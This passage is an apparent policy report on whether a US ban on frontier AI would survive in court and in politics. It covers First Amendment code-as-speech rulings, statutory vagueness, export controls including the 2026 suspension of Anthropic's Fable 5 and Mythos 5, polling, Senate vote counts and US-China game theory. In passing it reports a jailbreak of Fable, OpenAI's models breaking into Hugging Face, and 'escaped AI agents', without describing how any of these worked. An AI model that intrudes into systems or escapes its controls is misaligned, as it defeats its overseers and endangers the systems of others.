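As Rozenshtein explains, the full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the dispute ended before the full court ruled. The best-known ruling on code as speech therefore has no legal force, even in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, though judges elsewhere still cite its reasoning.

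Two other appeals courts did issue rulings that are binding in their own regions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, and said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did.

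A February 2026 ruling makes the protection less certain. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns. The company had challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to people who are not licensed manufacturers. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its files were expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. If the Court takes the case, its answer could matter more for AI than *Bernstein* does.

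None of these rulings settles how to treat a model's weights, a file of a trillion numbers, or how much danger justifies suppressing a program that people can read. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, applies the slogan "code is speech" to language models and opposes export controls on them. The comparison to speech is strongest for an academic who posts a few pages of code for a new training method. It is much weaker for a company that wants to run the code on 100,000 chips, because *Corley* allows a government to restrict what code does.

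### Research and secrecy at birth

A ban on research could forbid experiments, the publication of results, or both. The government already restricts many experiments, including those on human subjects and dangerous pathogens, and it could defend a rule against running certain tests on large clusters in the same way. But the Supreme Court has never said exactly how far the First Amendment protects scientific inquiry itself. Mark and Scher expect the amendment to protect academic AI research, and commercial research perhaps less strongly. A rule that forbade work on particular questions, regardless of equipment or scale, would look much like a restriction on ideas.

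The closest model for restricting publication is the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946. Its "restricted data" category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Unless the government declassifies it, this information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has reviewed it. The rule applies even to private and academic researchers who have never worked for the government.

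Only one court has directly tested this rule against the First Amendment. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal trial judge blocked publication, reasoning that a nuclear war could end free speech along with life itself. During the appeal, another newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. So no appeals court decided whether Congress can make an idea secret as soon as someone thinks of it, and the trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

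Mark and Scher conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) that classifying AI research would lead to classic prior restraints, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. This is a significant concession because both support restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher led the draft agreement that would forbid some research. Mark presents the analysis as a starting point because the subject lay outside the supervising team's expertise.

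In *The Progressive*, the government could point to actual hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. A government lawyer could now cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, but it would not show that one more paper on efficient training would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Most such papers improve efficiency by a few per cent, and any danger comes from their combined effect.

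### Can a statute define superintelligence?

Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to give police and prosecutors a standard to follow. A developer charged under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would argue that the phrase "most domains" does neither. The law would need a list of domains, a way to count them and a specified human benchmark. A chatbot may know more medicine than most doctors but be unable to fold a shirt, so the verdict could depend on whether the jury counted physical tasks.

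In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then guess how risky it was. Judges would face a similar problem if they had to imagine how a model might perform after someone "easily modified" it. However, the Court said in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is not vague merely because the facts are hard to prove. Congress could define superintelligence as a score above a stated level on tests that the new department publishes. Developers might still be unsure whether a model would score above that level, but they would know what the law forbade.

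The Standard reports that the bill requires recklessness for certain offences, which also helps the government because a prosecutor would have to show more than an innocent mistake. A compute threshold avoids most of the problem because a developer can count operations in advance. A law against "research that advances frontier AI" would be the hardest to defend because a researcher may learn only years later what an idea advanced.

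### Property and the powers of Congress

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. A ban could destroy much of the value of a half-trained model or a cluster built for training. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court generally required compensation when a rule destroys all the value of land, but it added that owners of other property should expect new rules that might make their property worthless. Chips would also keep some value under most proposals, because companies could use them to run existing models or sell them.

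If officials took the chips, the owners' case would be much stronger. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, in that case a farmer's raisins. That holding would affect the stricter hardware policy that Scher and colleagues considered, in which governments decommission existing chips. Having to compensate owners could make such a policy very expensive but wouldn't make it unconstitutional.

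Congress would have little trouble showing that it can regulate training. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power over interstate commerce covers even cannabis that patients grow at home for their own use, and frontier developers buy chips and sell services across the country. Theoretical work by a lone academic is a harder case, since the Court has sometimes rejected federal laws about activity that is not economic. The government would argue that it cannot enforce the wider ban without controlling that work too, which is close to the argument that won in *Raich*.

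Delegating rule-making from Congress to an agency is also less of an obstacle than it may appear. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of illegal substances, even though the additions created new crimes. Letting the secretary change a compute threshold each year seems comparable, if Congress specifies in the statute what the threshold is supposed to achieve.

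But an agency cannot claim that power under an old, vague statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models in general or classify AI research. Congress could solve this by passing a law that explicitly grants the power.

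Ordinary procedure might then make the agency too slow. Mark and Scher write that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. These steps can take up to eight months in total, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. In that time, algorithmic progress could halve the compute needed for a given ability. Congress could exempt the threshold from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend.

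### What a president could do alone

Without a new law, a president could not simply order American companies to stop training frontier models. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president would therefore have to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. Mark and Scher think it a poor basis for a ban because Congress meant it to secure supplies for national defence, and a ban would restrict those supplies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows sanctions on dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. It does not cover purely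 domestic activity, and an amendment bars the president from using it to control "informational materials".

Export controls can apply inside American laboratories. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Strict controls on weights could therefore prevent many of a company's own researchers from accessing its models, but they would not stop American citizens from training a model for American customers.

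The fundamental-research exclusion gives universities extra protection. The export rules do not cover technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. A foreign doctoral student can therefore work on a new training method in an American department without a licence. The exclusion does not cover chips, or weights that a company shares with the department in confidence. The wider policy, set out in a 1985 directive from President Reagan, is that the government should classify research if national security requires control and otherwise leave it unrestricted.

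The exclusion rests on regulations and a directive, so a president could try to narrow it, but would then have to defend the result under the First Amendment. Less conspicuously, an agency can often decline to fund efficient-training research, as long as it still spends its money as Congress directed. However, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Grant conditions could therefore stop a federally funded project, but probably not the same professor's privately funded work.

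### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of the world's most capable models out of service. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered it by letter on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

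The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China but had never issued one this broad. The legal difficulty was that Anthropic's users never receive the weights, because they send questions to the company's computers and get answers back.

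Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling that exchange a release of technology is a considerable stretch, since Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But he also pointed out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

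A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, before any court had settled the question. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the letter of 30 June as saying that a licence was "no longer required". The next day, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

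The episode shows that a president can get a frontier product withdrawn quickly under a doubtful legal theory, because a company may prefer to comply and negotiate. It is weaker evidence that a president could impose a ban. The directive lasted 18 days and did not stop Anthropic from training models. It also conflicted with an executive order issued earlier that month, which had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the preclearance system that the executive order had disclaimed. A ban lasting years would give companies far more reason to sue and would give judges time to decide.

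### Europe and China

European Union law protects research more explicitly but also makes it easier to limit. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and academic freedom be respected. Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights if they are set out in law, serve a genuine public interest, go no further than necessary and leave the essence of the right intact.

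In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University out of Budapest. It relied partly on Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research and academic freedom. The Charter allows limits on these freedoms only if they are necessary and leave the essence of the right intact. A cap on very large training runs would probably pass the necessity test if the evidence of danger were good, but a ban on a whole field of university research might not leave the essence of the right intact. National constitutions could add obstacles, notably Germany's, which protects research without the express limits that it places on ordinary speech.

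Article 47 of China's constitution also mentions the freedom to do scientific research, but Article 51 subordinates citizens' rights to the interests of the state. Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws, so no court would block a ban on frontier research if the leadership wanted one. The government already requires AI systems to uphold "socialist core values", and Paradis describes audits of both training data and the systems' answers.

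### Which restrictions carry the most legal risk?

The following ratings are rough and assume that Congress has passed a carefully drafted law. Without one, most federal measures from level 3 upwards would probably fail for lack of authority.

| Level | Main objection in an American court | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Forces companies to speak | Low to moderate |
| 2. Testing and audit | Tests may judge a model by its words | Low to moderate |
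| 3. Licensing or blocking power | Requires permission before release | Moderate |
| 4. Waiting periods | Delays release even of safe models | Moderate |
| 5. Pause above a compute threshold | Restricts the making of an expressive product | Moderate |
| 6. Permanent cap | As for a pause, with no end date | Moderate to high |
| 6. Prohibition of superintelligence | Vague definition of a crime | Moderate to high |
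| 7. Complete ban | Suppresses research and publication | Very high |

Even disclosure rules could fail in court. Courts used to uphold most rules that made businesses state plain facts, but according to Lawfare, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about pregnancy centres made that less certain. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. LawAI reports that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its First Amendment claim. The case is on appeal. Requiring companies to report serious incidents to a regulator should be easier to defend than requiring them to state publicly how they build their models.

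The order of the middle levels depends on whether judges see training as speech. If they do, Mark and Scher think a licensing system is legally safer than a moratorium, because it can include clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and can require the government to justify a refusal. If judges see training as conduct, a pause based purely on compute may be safer than a licensing system whose officials read a model's answers and decide which are acceptable.

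Level 7 can't avoid the constitutional problem in a similar way, because it has to restrict ideas to work. When part of a statute is unconstitutional, American courts usually strike down that part and keep the rest if it can operate alone. Litigation could therefore reduce a complete ban to a cap on training, leaving universities free to publish the methods that would gradually undermine that cap.

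## Is there political support for a ban in the United States?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and want the government to do more to regulate it. Majorities also oppose building superintelligence when pollsters ask about it directly. But very few people want AI development to stop altogether. The president, who is in office until January 2029, opposes even mandatory licensing and can veto any bill. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, but not by enough to override a veto.

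### What Americans tell pollsters

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the speed of AI development. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". The question measures unease, and someone who gave that answer might want anything from safety reports to a complete ban.

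Majorities of a similar size say the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. In March 2026, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", up from 69% in April 2025. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a similar question about the federal government from 9 to 13 October 2026. Two-thirds of all respondents and 54% of Republicans said it was not doing enough, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

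CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely.

Voters respond differently when asked about superintelligence. In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

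The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be built. The figure comes from an advocacy group, and it combines people who would accept superintelligence on certain conditions with people who never would.

Voters can consistently oppose superintelligence and still not want AI development to stop. They lose nothing by opposing superintelligence, which nobody sells yet, but stopping development could deprive them of improvements to a product they use. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Casar seems to have noticed this, telling reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

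None of these questions mentions university research, prison terms or what the United States should do if China carries on, so support for a level 7 ban is hard to estimate. The CBS result suggests that support is far below the 58% who oppose superintelligence.

Many Americans worry about AI for reasons that support laws other than a complete ban. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans), which is the danger a complete ban is mainly meant to prevent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. A ban on frontier research would do little to prevent this, because specialised driving software would remain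 legal.

### How much the issue matters to voters

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they did not have to weigh AI against concerns such as food prices. The cost of living and government corruption were among midterm voters' top concerns, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026).

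AI did affect some campaigns, including the race for governor of Ohio and the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article that draws on the Washington Post. Some Republican candidates in those states and elsewhere distanced themselves from President Trump's approach to AI, especially his support for data centres. Many communities also voted to restrict data centres, though Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes this mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

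Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. The two parties had been roughly level in April. The seven-point lead gives Democrats some reason to talk about AI, but it is weak evidence that voters would reward them for an outright ban, because the question wasn't about a ban.

### Counting votes in Congress

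PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported on election night, 3 November, that the Democrats had won the Senate. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reported that after the last race, in Alaska, they had gained nine seats and held a majority of 56 to 44, including independents who sit with them, such as Sanders. CNA's *Democrat Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat* reported that they led the House by 254 to 168 on 11 November, with 13 races undecided.

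The table uses those numbers and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | at least 254 | none |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | none |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 254 | up to 36 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

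A filibuster lets a minority of senators prolong debate on most bills until 60 senators vote to end it. Certain budget bills are exempt, but a criminal prohibition would not qualify. A simple majority could change the rule, as it did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. Changing it to pass a ban would achieve little, because the president could still veto the bill.

Landes also warns that Democrats may not all support a bill with 20-year prison sentences, and another Republican vote would be needed for each Democrat who voted no. Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have so far offered milder plans. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that in September Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight.

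The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not come close to a vote. According to The Standard, the House bill is with the oversight committee and the Senate bill is with the Commerce Committee. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, joined Casar as an original sponsor and has since called for a pause and a ban to top the Democratic agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his then. Democrats will chair the committees by then, so the sponsors will have a much better chance of getting hearings, and perhaps a House vote. A vote would at least show how many Democrats support the prison terms and whether any Republicans will join them.

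Bills milder than a ban have Republican sponsors. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Scripps News describes both as bipartisan responses to the demand for guardrails.

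But a Republican sponsor does not guarantee progress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors only from Connecticut and Tennessee, and no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it.

Congress sometimes gets a measure past a reluctant president by attaching it to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence authorisation. Requirements for audits or incident reports could pass that way. A ban would be much harder to hide in such a bill, because it would block the main business plan of several of the country's most valuable companies.

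### What the president has said

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams reported. In the same speech he announced that government documents would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. So he was probably talking about AI in general and may not have considered whether to permit machines that surpass humans. He therefore has slightly more room to oppose such machines than the quotation suggests.

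Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models, though The Standard notes that it also contains measures on national security risks. The June order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose a pause, which Trump opposes, and then require the approval that the order rules out.

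By November he sounded a little more cautious. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA, which also quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Nothing in these remarks suggests he would sign a pause, let alone a permanent ban.

Public disapproval has not given Trump an obvious reason to change course. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, but 80% of MAGA Republicans approved, and they make up about six in ten Republicans. Other Republicans split almost evenly. A Republican senator who fears a primary challenge would have to worry about MAGA Republicans first. Trump also doesn't have to face voters again, because the Constitution limits presidents to two terms.

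Trump's veto threatens licensing as well as a ban, because a law requiring approval before release would contradict his executive order. Democrats would need the same 11 Republican senators to override him. Unlike a ban, though, a government power to intervene against dangerous models already has some Republican support, so Trump might accept a version that he could present as national security policy. His administration already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

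### Who would pay for a ban?

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which called AI deployment an engine of American economic growth. That is about 2% of the country's annual output, although some of the money goes abroad. A ban on development would affect construction workers, chip suppliers and local governments, because it would remove much of the reason to build more data centres, even if existing ones stayed in use.

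Many voters would feel the effects of a ban through their savings. Gallup finds that about six in ten American adults own shares. By late 2025 the seven largest technology companies made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, the index that many pension funds follow. TechRadar notes that AI companies' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs. If a ban ended those expectations, shares could fall as soon as Congress looked likely to pass it, years before anyone could see whether it had prevented a disaster.

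The industry also spends directly on politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. This is a large sum in American politics, but the four companies plan to spend that much about every 80 minutes. They could afford to give far more if they saw a ban as a real threat.

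Some industry money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Industry lobbying can also fail, at least on the question of whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite lobbying by technology companies.

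Companies disagree about how much regulation they want, but the heads of the leading laboratories are not asking for a ban. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals that would reach levels 3 and 4 by letting the government block unsafe models and possibly adding waiting periods. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of LawAI replied that Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophe.

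Think tanks give politicians public reasons to oppose the bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), whose funders include technology companies, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep living costs higher. The argument about costs could be effective, since voters said in November that living costs mattered to them.

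### Who wants restrictions?

Some of the bill's most persuasive supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Their support makes it harder for senators to dismiss the danger as science fiction, but a few public endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

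Groups outside the industry that are angry about AI want different things. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, focuses on how employers use AI and workers' right to bargain over it. Parents whose children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to the Senate in September 2025, and Hawley then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Legislators could meet most of these demands without stopping companies from training new models.

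Religious and conservative figures have come closer to supporting a ban. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Bannon also attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. Sanders would need allies like him to win over 11 Republican senators. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, may not help, because it presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", which is the language of the Democratic left.

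### Did the 2026 incidents change opinion or votes?

The share of adults who said AI was advancing too quickly was nearly the same in polls taken before and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in September, according to AP-NORC.

The two polls are not exactly comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC results chose one of the three speeds. Among people with an opinion, 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's were worried about speed. The different answer options could explain the whole gap, so these results don't establish that worry fell, but they show no sign of a surge. Dissatisfaction with regulation shows no surge either, since Quinnipiac's 74% in March was higher than ABC's two-thirds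 in October.

People may have come to feel more strongly without changing their answers, which these numbers would not show. Politicians did change their behavior. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. In September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they urged their leaders to speed up oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reported. Sanders and Casar presented their own bill as a response to security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Common Dreams.

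Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by the end of October. It was in recess before the midterms for part of that time, so its inaction is weak evidence of what it might do in 2027. Still, the incidents helped advance audits and shutdown requirements that had Republican sponsors, while the ban remained a proposal from the Democratic left.

### Would a larger accident produce a ban?

Some supporters of a ban expect a worse accident to overcome the opposition. Disasters sometimes lead Congress to pass laws quickly, particularly if a legislator has a bill ready. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress unanimously passed a law that made companies prove their drugs worked before selling them. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959. The law made approval stricter but did not ban drug development.

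Nuclear accidents led Germany, but not the United States, to abandon nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American regulator stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, then resumed under tighter rules. The United States also kept its reactors running after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011. In Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of the country's reactors only the year before, but she closed the oldest ones within days of the disaster, and parliament soon voted to shut the rest by 2022. Germany had a powerful anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law once before, so Merkel could return to a policy that much of the country already supported.

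An AI disaster would also have to make people blame frontier development. If an experimental model escaped from an American laboratory and shut down hospitals, a pause on training would be an obvious response. If criminals caused the same damage with a model already on sale, Congress might restrict access to it instead, and companies would argue that they needed better models for defence. If the model came from China, many Republicans would probably want American laboratories to move faster.

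Support for a ban may be broad but shallow enough for the industry to defeat. Voters dislike AI, but they rank other problems higher and don't want to lose the products they use, while the companies would fight a ban as a threat to their existence. Alternatively, a majority may be ready to back a ban after a triggering event. Most people already distrust the technology, Sanders has a bill ready, and a president who calls warnings about AI a "hoax" might reverse himself after a catastrophe, as Merkel did on nuclear power after Fukushima.

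The first reading fits the events of 2026 better, because a serious incident did not shift the polls or bring about a vote on a ban. That reading might not hold after an accident that killed many people, and nobody has evidence from an AI disaster on that scale. Even then, the most likely emergency measure would be a pause on large training runs, since Congress could write one in a few pages and many voters already want AI to slow down. Congress would outlaw university research only if the shock lasted much longer, because few voters are asking for that and the courts would probably block it.

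## Would China and other countries join a ban?

An American ban would not stop laboratories in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the American lead at six to twelve months. A ban meant to last for years would therefore need China's agreement. The two governments have begun to talk about the risks of AI, but neither has offered to slow down.

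### What one country could achieve alone

A country that stops may stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because its rival soon runs out of things to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of this. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, it catches a stopped leader after

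T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months,

where G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Both figures can hold only if the follower initially gets about 80% of its progress from the leader through diffusion. Nobody has measured how much Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. If they learned nothing, they would catch up in six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate.

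If China depends heavily on diffusion from the United States, an American ban would also be more effective than it looks. In Gan's example, the follower's own research advances at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. China would take the lead after a year and then advance much more slowly than American companies would have. But the ban would give American researchers and investors a reason to move abroad, which the model leaves out.

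In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month American pause used for safety research cuts this to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. But a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month one cuts the chance to 7%. All of these results assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from both. Without that assumption, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is still 79%.

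### Why both sides might race

Two governments can both prefer a joint pause to a race and still end up racing. Gan illustrates this with a game in which each country gets 1 point for surviving, and control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries split those 4 points equally if both pause or both race, but a country that races alone takes them all. A catastrophe would wipe out both countries' points. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. A country also loses 0.8 points if it races and 0.2 if it pauses.

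A country that races alone therefore expects 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 points. The table lists the American score first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States gets a higher payoff by racing whether China pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

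The outcome changes if both governments think superintelligence would probably destroy the winner too. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, racing alone is worth less than a joint pause once the lone racer's risk of catastrophe exceeds 34%. The next table shows three levels of risk and assumes the danger is the same whether one country races or both do.

| Risk if anyone races | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
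|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

At a 30% risk, each government still wants to race. At 50%, each wants to pause if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race, so an agreement depends on trust. Above 70%, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because racing takes more resources and nobody is likely to survive to benefit from winning.

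Both governments have to hold this belief, and in the middle range each also has to know that the other holds it. If the American government put the risk at 50% while the Chinese government accepted Gan's original figures, China would gain by breaking a pause. The American government would expect this and race too.

States compete over AI for power as well as money. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that the first state to build powerful AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", letting it get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could provide this. But a government might even consider a preventive war if it believed that AI could provide such an advantage.

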